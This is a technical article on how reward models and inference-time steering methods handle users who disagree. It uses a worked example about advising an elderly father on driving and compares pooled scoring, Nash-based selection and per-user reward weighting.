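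A high number here is hard to interpret, because a reward model whose scores lie close together gives nearly equal probabilities to all the options, which can resemble a divided population by accident. Ranking groups by how well the model matches them is more informative. On US survey questions, these rankings were similar across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched respondents were from the American South and had less formal education. A developer who swapped one of these reward models for another would probably still favour the same groups. The models date from 2023, so newer ones may favour different groups.

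Yang also tried describing a group in the prompt, for example by telling the reward model to answer as a woman would. This hardly changed the scores, and most reward models matched the group's opinions better without the description. Users therefore can't rely on describing themselves in the prompt to bring the scores closer to their own opinions.

Averages can also hide biases in the reward model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models for social bias and examined five of them closely. Leading models scored text higher when it contradicted stereotypes of race and religion, but also when it matched stereotypes of gender and profession. These biases cancelled out, so the overall bias was close to zero. The choice of dataset also mattered. Of the five models, the one that looked least biased on one dataset showed the strongest gender stereotypes on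 another.

### How to test for a hidden disagreement

The basic check is to calculate every result separately for each group. The table shows these separate results for the driving example, assuming noise-free users in the first row and noisy users in the other two.

| Measure | All users | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers that the fixed scores put in the right order | 63% | 83% | 33% |
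| How often A beats D | 68% | 95% | 27% |
| How often C beats D | 69% | 69% | 69% |

In the pooled data, A and C look equally good against D. Only the group columns show that almost three-quarters of group 2's choices go against A. A developer should therefore report the win rate in the worst-off group as well as the average.

The same check works for groups of comparisons. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested a general-purpose reward model on comparisons that raters had made for either helpfulness or harmlessness. It agreed with the raters 68 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 52 per cent on harmlessness, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reward models trained on only one type of comparison reached 73 per cent on that type and about 32 per cent on the other. Accuracy that far below 50 per cent means the two standards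 often favour opposite answers, so one score per answer can't match both.

Each group needs enough comparisons. If a group's true win rate is 60 per cent, a developer who wants an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from 50 per cent, with a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

or roughly 200 comparisons per group. Detecting a win rate of 55 per cent takes about 780. Showing that two groups differ from each other, with one at 60 per cent and the other at 50, takes about 390 in each. A group that makes up 5 per cent of users would supply 200 comparisons only in a random sample of 4,000, so it's usually cheaper to recruit members of small groups deliberately.

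These numbers assume that every comparison comes from a different person. If each person makes ten comparisons, and any two by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the group needs 1.9 times as many comparisons. When a developer tests many groups, the lowest result will be partly bad luck. If ten groups all had a true win rate of 60 per cent, with 200 comparisons each, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 55 per cent. The developer should retest the group with the lowest result on new comparisons before drawing conclusions.

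Tests by demographic group can also miss the disagreement. If people over and under 50 were both split 60–40 on whether the father should drive, the fixed scores would be 63 per cent accurate for both age groups. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within groups, which suggests that such cases are common. Calculating accuracy for each rater avoids this problem if raters make enough comparisons, because the results would cluster around two values, 83 per cent and 33 per cent.

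When the data don't record who made each comparison, a developer can train the reward model to show where choices conflict. In the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each answer a range of possible scores, described for instance by a mean and a variance. The measure r² is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest comes from hidden context, such as who made each comparison. For the two groups' actual ratings in the driving example, r² is only 0.12.

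Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together. Because the two goals conflicted, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to get around safety training, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on harmlessness. A second version of their method, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible scores for each answer, lowered the rate to 13 per cent when they judged answers by the low end of that range.

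Since r² was below 1 even for comparisons made to a single standard, a developer needs a similar dataset for reference. A low r² can also mean that raters chose carelessly. Pan and colleagues instead use two test sets, one of pairs on which raters agreed and one of pairs on which they didn't. They measure accuracy on the first set and check that the predicted win probability stays near 50 per cent on the second. The second test catches a reward model that is confident about disputed pairs, but a model that had learned nothing would also pass it.

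Repeated ratings of the same answer can help distinguish disagreement from carelessness. Several people rate the answer, and some of them rate it again a few weeks later. If one person's two ratings typically differ about as much as ratings from different people do, the spread is mostly noise. In the driving example, group 1 would give A a 4 both times and group 2 would give it a 0 both times, so more careful rating would not narrow the gap.

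## Why a fixed score cannot settle a disagreement

If repeated ratings confirm that the two groups in the driving example disagree about A and B, a more accurate reward model or a larger candidate pool would not resolve the disagreement. Four arguments support this conclusion. They differ in strength, and one would apply even if the developer knew every user's ratings.

### Different populations behind the same scores

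A second population in which every user rates A at 2.4, B at 1.6, C at 1.8 and D at 1.0 would have the same average ratings as the split population. A reward model that predicts average ratings perfectly would therefore give the same four scores in both cases. Best-of-N, tilting, pessimism and token-level guidance use only the base model and the score, so they treat the two populations alike, however many samples they draw. If the program returns A, everyone in the second population gets their favourite answer, but group 2 in the split population gets an answer it rates 0.

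This proof requires no assumption about how people choose, but how much it matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants only the highest average satisfaction should return A to both populations, and so loses nothing by being unable to tell them apart. A developer who would rather give the split population C does need to tell them apart, because returning C to the united population would lower every user's satisfaction by 0.6 points.

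Information can also be lost earlier, when the developer collects comparisons. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that when anonymous raters must pick one of two answers, a developer can learn only the overall percentage who pick each. In the split population with noisy users, raters pick A over D 68 per cent of the time. The same figure could come from raters who all waver, from two fixed camps, or from a population in which 36 per cent firmly prefer A and the other 64 per cent have no preference and choose at random. If a developer should respond differently to two of these populations, any test based on the data will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

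They also work out what a developer learns by asking the same rater twice. In the split population, two different raters disagree about A and D 44 per cent of the time, but the same rater contradicts an earlier choice only 21 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same 68 per cent chance of picking A, both figures would be 44 per cent. The difference between them equals half the variance in raters' average choices, with each choice scored as +1 or −1. The developer can detect raters with no preference only by letting them say so. The proof assumes that a rater makes the second choice independently of the first. Raters who remember and repeat their first choice would make the lasting disagreement look larger than it is.

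*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can recover the average ratings, which anonymous comparisons can't reveal. The developer shows each pair of answers to one rater from every group and keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. In the example, both raters would pick A over D 25.6 per cent of the time, and both would pick D 3.5 per cent of the time. When they agree, the odds that they pick A are therefore 7.4 to 1, or e². The exponent 2 is the sum of the groups' rating gaps, +3 and −1, so if the groups are the same size, the average gap is half of that, or 1.

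In a test with simulated preferences about length, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. It discards every disputed pair, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any training loss of this kind must discard those pairs to recover the right answer. The resulting average is more accurate, but it still doesn't show that the groups disagree.

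Knowing the exact win rate for every pair of answers would not be enough either. Suppose half the users rank the answers A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Every pair ties at 50–50, just as it would if half ranked them C, A, B and half ranked them B, A, C. Yet half the users in the second population rank C first, while nobody in the first does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of ambiguity to show that no method based on win rates alone can always return each answer as often as people rank it first.

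### Stronger steering and the smaller group

The next table shows each group's average satisfaction when best-of-N uses the average scores.

| N | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 3.26 | 0.64 | 2.21 |
| 16 | 3.99 | 0.01 | 2.40 |

At N = 4, group 2 has lost more than half of the satisfaction it had without steering, although the overall average keeps improving. Every score here is correct, whereas the harm from the flattering answer E came from an error in the reward model. A developer who checked only average quality would therefore have no reason to stop. Tilting has the same effect, with group 2's average falling to 1.02 at beta = 1 and 0.61 at beta = 0.5.

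For the tilted distribution, as steering gets stronger (as 1/beta increases), a group's average satisfaction changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and the group's own ratings, calculated over the answers the steered model currently gives. Slightly stronger steering therefore helps a group when this covariance is positive, meaning that the group tends to prefer higher-scored answers. At the base model, the covariance is 0.72 for group 1 and −0.23 for group 2, so even very light steering hurts group 2.

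A little steering can help the minority. Suppose half of the base model's answers were garbled and everyone rated them 0, while the other four answers kept their relative odds. Group 2's average would rise from 0.69 at N = 1 to 1.08 at N = 3, then fall to 0.19 at N = 16. It rises at first because the first few samples mostly replace garbled answers, and falls later because further samples mostly replace other answers with A.

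The outcome also depends on which answer scores highest. If the reward model had learned from noise-free comparisons, C would rank first and A second. Group 2's average would then fall to about 1.02 at N = 5 before climbing towards 1.80 as C replaced A in the output. Stronger steering can therefore hurt a minority, but the developer has to measure whether it does.

Best-of-N can also turn a tiny majority into a one-sided result. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two groups of almost equal size prefer different answers, and fully optimising the reward always produces the slightly larger group's choice. If the driving assistant could give only A or B, and 51 per cent of users were in group 1, the average scores would be 2.04 and 1.96. Best-of-16 would return A more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of users changed sides, it would return B just as reliably. Tilting at beta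 = 1 would multiply the odds of the majority's answer by only 1.08 in either case. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small mistake in combining people's judgements may hardly affect the scores, but strong optimisation can magnify its effect on the output.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They compare what a group gets from a model optimised for the pooled reward with what it would get from one optimised for its own reward. The pooled win rates are averages of the groups' win rates, weighted by group size, so with two groups, a group's own win rate differs from the pooled one by the other group's share times the difference between the two groups' win rates. For A against D, this is 0.6 × 68, or 41 percentage points, for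 group 2 and 0.4 × 68, or 27 points, for group 1. Different win rates imply different rewards, which lead to different tilted distributions, so the group must lose something under the pooled reward. The guaranteed loss is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences.

The theorem guarantees a smaller loss than its published formula implies, because the last step of the proof drops a square. The guaranteed loss still depends on the group's size and how unusual the group is. The theorem also measures loss against a separate model for each group. Even a developer who knew both groups' ratings could not match that standard with one shared answer, so the theorem doesn't show how much of the loss comes from using a single reward.

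Their experiments give more direct evidence. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, one that wanted answers a schoolchild could understand and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's preferences correctly 67 per cent of the time and the second group's 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72 per cent for the first group and fell to 42 per cent for the second.

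Chakraborty and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on rewards learned from three such pairs of groups. When the two groups were the same size, the trained model's answers beat the original's 52 to 54 per cent of the time by the second group's standards. When the second group was outnumbered ten to one, the win rate fell to 45 or 46 per cent in all three pairs, so training had made the model slightly worse by that group's standards. Each test used only 50 prompts and simulated raters.

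### When majorities run in a circle

A third argument concerns majorities that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose three users rank three of the answers as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A: tell him to stop | C: abide by a driving test | B: back his choice |
| User 2 | C: abide by a driving test | B: back his choice | A: tell him to stop |
| User 3 | B: back his choice | A: tell him to stop | C: abide by a driving test |

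Each user has a consistent ranking. User 3, for instance, might want to leave the decision to the father but prefer plain advice to making him take a test. Yet two of the three users prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. No fixed score can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than C, C higher than B, and B higher than A.

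A reward model trained on equal numbers of these three types of user would give all three answers the same score. If the types made up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of users, in the table's order, C would get the highest score, even though 65 per cent of users prefer A to C. With strong steering, everyone would get C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to show that optimising a fitted reward can put all the probability on one answer.

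Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, some set of scores puts every pair of answers in the order the majority prefers unless those preferences form a cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so a developer only has to check triples.

It is less clear how common cycles are in practice. Liu and colleagues mixed the six possible rankings of three answers in random proportions, and about 6 per cent of the resulting populations had a cycle. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that each person draws a ranking at random and that no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than the others, but real users often agree that some answers are plainly bad.

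*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four sets of 216 to 363 cases with cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on several qualities. The cycles came from changing the criterion between comparisons, for example from honesty to helpfulness. One person could also produce a cycle by changing criteria. Because the researchers selected cases that formed cycles, we can't use the number of cases to estimate how often cycles occur.

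Cycles are a problem for a developer who wants to follow majority preferences. They can't occur among average ratings, because numbers always have an order. A developer who can measure those averages and wants to maximise them can ignore this argument.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

One way to handle cycles is to stop using a single score. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The paper's main method, Best-of-Nash, has four steps.

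1. Sample N answers from the base model.
2. Run the preference model on every pair.
3. Find probabilities for the N candidates such that no candidate would beat an answer drawn with those probabilities more than half the time.
4. Draw one answer with those probabilities and return it.

The third step is a standard linear programming problem that always has a solution. The probabilities are a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose an answer and the preferred answer wins. If the three types of user in the cycle are equally common, each answer gets a probability of one third. With shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, A gets 50 per cent, B 30 and C 20. C now has the lowest probability, although it had the highest score. A has the highest probability because the only answer that beats it, B, loses heavily to C.

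A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, finds nearly the same probabilities by adjusting them repeatedly. The program starts with equal probabilities and calculates how often each candidate would beat an answer drawn from the current mix. It divides this win rate by a constant that controls the step size, multiplies the candidate's probability by the exponential of the result, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After many rounds, it averages the mixes. This is faster than linear programming for large pools, but both need 2,016 comparisons for 64 candidates.

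To measure how far an output falls short, Hosseini and colleagues use the duality gap. This is twice the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate against the output exceeds one half. They prove that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most

3 × ε × C_uni, provided that N is at least 4 × C_uni × log(2/ε)

Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of base-model answers. C_uni, the universal coverage, is 1 divided by the probability of the base model's rarest answer. For Nash Mirror Descent, the factor is 5 instead of 3. In the driving example, C_uni is 10. If ε is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.3, so no answer would beat the output more than 65 per cent of the time. The guarantee needs 212 samples. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because in some cases every method leaves a gap of at least about a third of ε × C_uni.

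Best-of-Nash requires wider coverage than reward-based methods do. The limit that Huang and colleagues found for reward-based methods grows with the square root of coverage and depends only on the answers the developer wants to match. Best-of-Nash also has to rule out stronger rivals, and any answer the base model can give might be one. Adding E, which has a probability of 1 per cent, would raise C_uni to 100 and the bound to 3, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1. The exact wording of a real answer is far less likely than that, so the guarantee is informative only if we treat all wordings of the same advice as one answer.

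Hosseini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate 64 answers to each of 100 prompts per dataset. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the chosen answer to the dataset's reference answer, counting draws as half a win.

| Dataset | One answer | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
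| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement came from having 64 candidates and a useful preference model, since picking the candidate with the highest Borda count did almost as well. In 73.8 per cent of the pools, that candidate beat every other one under the preference model, so Best-of-Nash would return it too. This suggests that cycles at the top of the ranking are much less common than random rankings would imply. In a separate test with 128 candidates and models trained on the same data, Best-of-Nash won 68 per cent of comparisons and ordinary best-of-N won 64 per cent. One automated judge made all these comparisons, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods treat people who disagree.

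In the driving example, Best-of-Nash doesn't help group 2. Like Nash learning from human feedback, it returns A whenever it can, because A wins 60 per cent of noise-free comparisons against every rival. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when one answer beats every rival. They describe Nash methods as a way to preserve minority preferences, but this applies only when no answer beats every rival. When one does, a 51 per cent majority is enough for the method to return it every time.

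Group 2 does slightly worse under Best-of-Nash than under best-of-N. D beats B by 60 to 40 in direct comparisons, although B has the higher average rating. When the pool contains only B and D, Best-of-Nash therefore picks D, which group 2 rates 1, while best-of-N picks B, which group 2 rates 4. With four samples, group 2's average satisfaction is 0.33 under Best-of-Nash and 0.64 under best-of-4.

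### One answer and two favourites

Even if the developer knows every user's exact ratings, group 1's favourite is still A and group 2's is still B. For each of the four answers, the two groups' ratings add up to 4 or less. So if the program uses the same probabilities for everyone, at least one group's average satisfaction will be 2 or less. Both groups could average 4 if each got its favourite. This limit applies to every reward model, preference model and voting rule that gives all users the same output.

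The argument is certain, but it matters less in practice because people can be content with an answer that isn't their favourite. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4 per cent of the prompts, at least two annotators accepted more than one answer. Only one prompt had no answer that two of them accepted. A developer can therefore often choose among several widely acceptable answers, although one annotator in three may still reject the answer chosen.

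The next table separates the effect of a fixed score from the effect of giving everyone the same answer. The first row is for strong steering, and the second is for a developer who wants to protect the worse-off group.

| What the program uses | Output | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | A for everyone | 4 | 0 |
| Each group's ratings | C for everyone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Each group's ratings and the user's group | A for group 1, B for group 2 | 4 | 4 |

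In the first row, group 2 is 4 points below its best possible result. With the groups' separate ratings, this developer can choose C, which recovers 1.8 points. That part of the loss comes from the fixed score, because the averages alone don't show that C suits both groups equally. The other 2.2 points come from giving both groups the same answer.

This division depends on the developer's goal. Switching from A to C lowers group 1's rating by 2.2 points and the overall average from 2.4 to 1.8. A developer who wants the highest average would keep A even after seeing the separate ratings, so for that developer, all of group 2's loss comes from giving everyone one answer. A single answer also can't satisfy all three users in the cycle. Choosing it at random spreads the disappointment among them, but whichever answer is chosen, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative.

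The method in the last row of the table requires identifying who is asking, and it works only if people can use different answers. If a brother and sister from opposite groups ask together what to tell their father, the assistant could show them both A and B, but they would still have to agree on what to say.

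## Adjusting the reward for each user at inference time

Two people who ask separately don't need the same answer, so the driving assistant can rerank its candidates by the ratings of the user's own group instead of the average scores. The candidates still come from the same base model. The table shows each group's average satisfaction under best-of-N.

| N | Group 1, average scores | Group 1, own ratings | Group 2, average scores | Group 2, own ratings |
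|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 3.26 | 3.37 | 0.64 | 2.90 |
| 16 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 0.01 | 3.94 |

With a large pool, group 1 gets A and group 2 gets B, and each group rates its answer 4. Group 2 needs a few more samples because the base model writes B less often than A. Group 1 gives up nothing. The difficulty is finding out what each user wants, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do so.

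### Letting users weight several goals

Suppose the developer has one reward for safety, which happens to match group 1's ratings, and one for independence, which matches group 2's. A user chooses weights w1 and w2 that add up to 1, and the program uses the reward

r(x, y) = w1 × r1(x, y) + w2 × r2(x, y)

Weights of 1 and 0 give group 1's ratings, weights of 0 and 1 give group 2's, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the average scores. Using the fixed reward is therefore equivalent to using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for every user.

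For reranking, the program only has to score each candidate with every reward model and add up the weighted results. Token-level guidance has to combine the goals before the answer is finished. In multi-objective decoding, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with a separate trained model for each goal. If the training worked perfectly, model i writes from the tilted distribution for its own reward, so its probabilities p_i are proportional to p × exp(r_i/beta). The target for the weighted reward is then

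t(y | x) = p1(y | x)^w1 × … × pM(y | x)^wM / Z(x)

Raising p_i to the power w_i multiplies its reward by w_i. The weights add up to 1, so the powers of p combine into a single p. In the example, equal weights at beta = 1 give probabilities of about 0.41 for A, 0.27 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.20 for D.

Shi and colleagues also derive the target for other penalties on distance. If the penalty is beta times the average of f(q/p) under the base model, for a smooth and strongly convex function f, the target is

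t(y | x) = p(y | x) × g( Σ w_i × f′(p_i(y | x) / p(y | x)) − Z(x) )

where f′ is the derivative of f, g is the inverse function of f′, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL penalty and the product formula above. The program avoids computing Z by building one answer greedily. At each step it picks the token for which the weighted product of the models' probabilities is highest.

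In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, each trained for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, multi-objective decoding achieved a combined reward 12.8 per cent higher than rewarded soups, a method that averages the models' parameters. All three goals had equal weight. As with ARGS, a percentage change in such scores is hard to interpret. Retraining a model for each weighting balanced harmlessness and humour better, but a service whose users choose thousands of weightings could not do that. Multi-objective decoding needs only one trained model per goal, though it must keep all of them in memory and they must share a vocabulary.

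GenARM leaves the base model unchanged. Xu and colleagues train one token-level reward model q_i per goal and multiply the base model's probability for each token by every q_i raised to the power w_i/beta. With GPT-4 judging helpfulness and harmlessness on 500 prompts, GenARM offered better trade-offs than rewarded soups and about the same as models retrained for each weighting. Two 7-billion-parameter reward models could also steer a 65-billion-parameter base model.

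*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) steers with even smaller models, training a small value function for each goal. At each step, the program computes a weighted sum of the goals' values for each of the base model's most likely next tokens, then multiplies that token's probability by exp(value/beta), where value is the weighted sum. To train a value function, the researchers have the base model write branching continuations of each prompt and label each unfinished text with the average reward of the answers that continue from it. They then use the value function to steer the base model, collect new branches and train again. Later rounds contain more of the high-scoring answers that the base model rarely writes, so the value function's estimates rise for openings that can lead to them.

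MAVIS achieved better combinations of rewards than rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding, and it matched or beat models retrained for each weighting. However, Carleton and colleagues kept adding rounds until MAVIS had the higher average reward on the test prompts at a similar or lower KL divergence, which biases the comparison in its favour. A separate language model also compared MAVIS with each competing method at equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, judging the two answers to each of 100 prompts twice, once in each order. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, MAVIS won 56.5 per cent of comparisons against multi-objective decoding and 67.5 per cent against rewarded soups. It won only 35.5 per cent against a model trained to follow weights written in the prompt, but 62 per cent against the same kind of model at 13 billion parameters. The models trained this way responded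 to changes in the weights much less reliably than MAVIS did.

Training the value functions for two summarisation goals took about 19 GPU-hours with the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 17 for reinforcement learning. At inference time, scoring ten candidate tokens on three goals would require 30 value estimates for every token of the answer. To reduce this number, Carleton and colleagues also trained a single value model with an output for each of three goals, which earned a higher combined reward than rewarded soups at five of six weightings.

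Adding token scores that were learned separately can itself cause an error. Suppose the weights are equal and beta = 1. Half of the answers that follow one opening earn 4 for safety and 0 for independence, and the other half earn 0 and 4. A second opening always leads to 3 for both. By the exact formula for a token's value, the first opening is worth 3.33 for each goal, because later steps could favour whichever half is better for that goal. The first opening therefore gets a higher combined score than the second, 3.33 against 3. But no answer earns 4 for both goals, so every answer after the first opening has a combined reward of only 2. In the driving example, the error only raises the probability of "At" from 0.61 to 0.62 when the weights are equal.

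### Inferring the weights from a few choices

HyRe, a method proposed by Lee and colleagues, adjusts the reward for each user from only a handful of choices between two answers. Most people can make such choices, even if they can't put a number on how much they care about safety. The method trains one reward model with many output heads, each giving its own score. All the heads learn from the same pooled comparisons, with no record of who made them, but a different fixed random network is added to each head's output, so the heads learn different ways of scoring answers from the same data.

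When a new user arrives, every head starts with the same weight. The program then counts the user's choices that head k predicts wrongly, L_k, and sets

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

This generalised form of Bayes' rule counts each head's errors, whereas the ordinary rule would use the probability each head gave to the user's choices. Counting errors limits the effect of a single careless choice, which could almost eliminate a good head under the ordinary rule. On one safety dataset, accuracy after ten labelled pairs was 71 per cent with error counts and 62 per cent with probabilities.

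Suppose one head has learned group 1's ratings and another has learned group 2's. A user picks D over A, which only the second head predicts. The second head's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and B becomes the top answer with a score of 2.92. After five such choices, the weight is 0.99. A choice between C and D would not help identify the user's group, because both groups prefer C.

Users' choices are noisy, so they sometimes mislead the program. In the example, group 1 picks A over D 95 per cent of the time, and group 2 picks D 73 per cent of the time. If the program sees one such choice and then steers strongly, group 1 averages 3.81 and group 2 averages 2.92, compared with 4 and 0 under the fixed reward. Personalising from a single choice therefore hurts group 1 slightly and helps group 2 a great deal, as long as a user's choice on one question indicates what they prefer on the next.

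Lee and colleagues report that five labelled pairs per task raised accuracy by 20 per cent across 32 personalisation tasks. Each task was a dataset with its own standard, such as harmlessness, rather than a record of one person's choices. Gains were smaller where the original reward model was already strong. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.4 per cent without HyRe. With HyRe, it scored 86.5 per cent using one labelled pair per category, 88.5 using five and 89.7 using ten. When choosing among several summaries, HyRe beat a random choice 63.5 per cent of the time after 16 examples, compared with 61.4 per cent for equally weighted heads.

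A hundred heads added only 0.03 per cent to the size of the 2-billion-parameter model and raised total time and memory by less than 1 per cent. But reweighting can't produce a preference that none of the heads has learned. Adapting to harmlessness raised accuracy on that standard only to 58 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a specially trained model.

### Using a preference stated in words

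A user can also describe what they want. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a single reward model that turns this description into weights. For each possible next token, the reward model computes features that might correspond to qualities such as expertise or brevity, and the token's reward is the weighted sum of those features. *PAD* then adds this reward to the log-probability of each of the base model's most likely tokens.

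Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns the features while the weights are held fixed. In the second, the features are frozen and the model learns to predict weights from descriptions. For a new user, only the weights change. Chen and colleagues prove that the reward the method can lose on an unfamiliar preference is at most proportional to the distance between the new weights and the nearest ones already covered. They report that PAD followed varied preferences, including some absent from training, better than methods that retrain the language model.

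REAR does without a reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, start from the idea that a language model's probabilities already reflect two rewards, one for answering the question and one for respecting the stated preference. Comparing an answer's probability with and without the preference text u isolates the second part, which the program can then amplify. It scores each candidate by

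log p(y | x, u) + (λ − 1) × log( p(y | x, u) / p(y | x) )

At λ = 1 this is just the answer's log-probability given the preference. Suppose a user adds "I think this is his decision", which raises the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers that of D from 0.40 to 0.33. D is still more likely, but at λ = 20, the paper's default, B scores 6.5 and D scores −4.8. In Yang's survey tests, describing a group in the prompt hardly changed a reward model's scores. REAR avoids that problem by using how the description changes the base model's probabilities instead.

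The researchers tested REAR with a 7-billion-parameter model on questions where the user had already stated a preference. The model's ordinary answers scored 67.0 for following that preference. Using REAR to choose the best of 16 answers raised the score to 74.1, and a search that chose at each step of the answer reached 77.7. On three of four tasks, choosing the best of 16 answers with REAR also beat doing so with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model.

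All the scores fell sharply when other conversation came between the preference and the question. After ten intervening turns, ordinary answers scored 8.5 and best-of-16 scored 18.3. After a hundred, they scored 4.0 and 5.6. If the preference barely affects the base model's output, few candidates follow it and the score barely reflects it.

| Method | What the user supplies | Models the program runs |
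|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding | Weights | One trained language model per goal |
| GenARM | Weights | Base model and one reward model per goal |
| MAVIS | Weights | Base model and one small value model per goal |
| HyRe with reranking | A few choices between answers | Base model and one reward model with many heads |
| PAD | A description | Base model, one reward model and its original version |
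| REAR | A description | Base model only |

### The case for control at inference time

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that this kind of adjustment should be a central goal of the field, because people weigh goals such as helpfulness, honesty and fairness differently and developers can't retrain a large model for every combination. It proposes that training should produce reusable models of the separate goals and of safety, and that a program should combine them once it knows the user's preferences.

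The paper separates goals a system may trade off from constraints it must never break. A weighted sum can't express a constraint. Suppose the father has failed two eye tests, and a new safety reward gives B a score of −3 and C a score of 0. A user who weights group 2's ratings at 0.9 and the new reward at 0.1 still gets B, which scores 3.3 to C's 1.62. If the developer treats safety as a constraint, the program removes B before it applies any weights, and this user gets C. Constraints also matter for methods that learn from users. Lee and colleagues warn that someone could feed HyRe examples chosen to steer it towards harmful answers, and they suggest filtering the examples and limiting what feedback can change.

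The cost of retraining is a good reason to wait until the model is in use to choose the weights. That doesn't mean a separate reward or value model has to do the steering, since developers can also train one language model to follow weights in its prompt. The evidence on that alternative is mixed, as the comparison with MAVIS showed. Distinguishing goals from constraints also doesn't settle who decides which values are constraints. Group 2 might regard the father's right to decide as the constraint that must never be traded away.

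### What a weighted sum cannot choose

If the weight on group 1's ratings is w, the four answers score as follows.

| Answer | Score | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell him to stop | 4w | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| B: back his choice to drive | 4(1 − w) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| C: agree to abide by a driving test | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| D: take no side | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

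No weighting puts C first, because at least one of A and B always scores 2 or more. A program with a large enough pool will therefore never return C. Yet C is the best answer for anyone who wants to avoid giving either group something it rates 0. C's two ratings add up to 3.6, and the total would have to be above 4 for any weighting to favour C. If both groups rated C at 2.2, it would win for weights between 0.45 and 0.55.

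The problem can also affect a single user. Someone who cares equally about safety and independence might consider an independent driving test (C) ideal, but moving the slider between the two goals switches the answer directly from B to A. A developer could add a third reward for relying on outside evidence, on which C would score well. HyRe could also return C if one of its heads happened to rank C first. Both approaches require a reward that the original two don't contain.

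### Setting the weights

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. If a new version of the independence reward doubled all its scores, the point at which A overtakes B would move from w = 0.5 to w = 0.67, and a user who had chosen 0.6 for safety would get B instead of A. In the GenARM experiment, Xu and colleagues raised the helpfulness coefficient from 0 to 1 while lowering the harmlessness coefficient from 5 to 0. Users who see a slider marked from 0 to 100 per cent rely on the developer to have calibrated it sensibly.

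A wrong guess about a user's weights also leaves that user worse off. A program that identified a user's group correctly with probability q, whichever group that was, would give that user an average of 4q. It would have to be right more than 60 per cent of the time to beat the overall average of 2.4 from giving everyone A, and more than 45 per cent of the time to beat giving everyone C, although C never leaves a user with 0.

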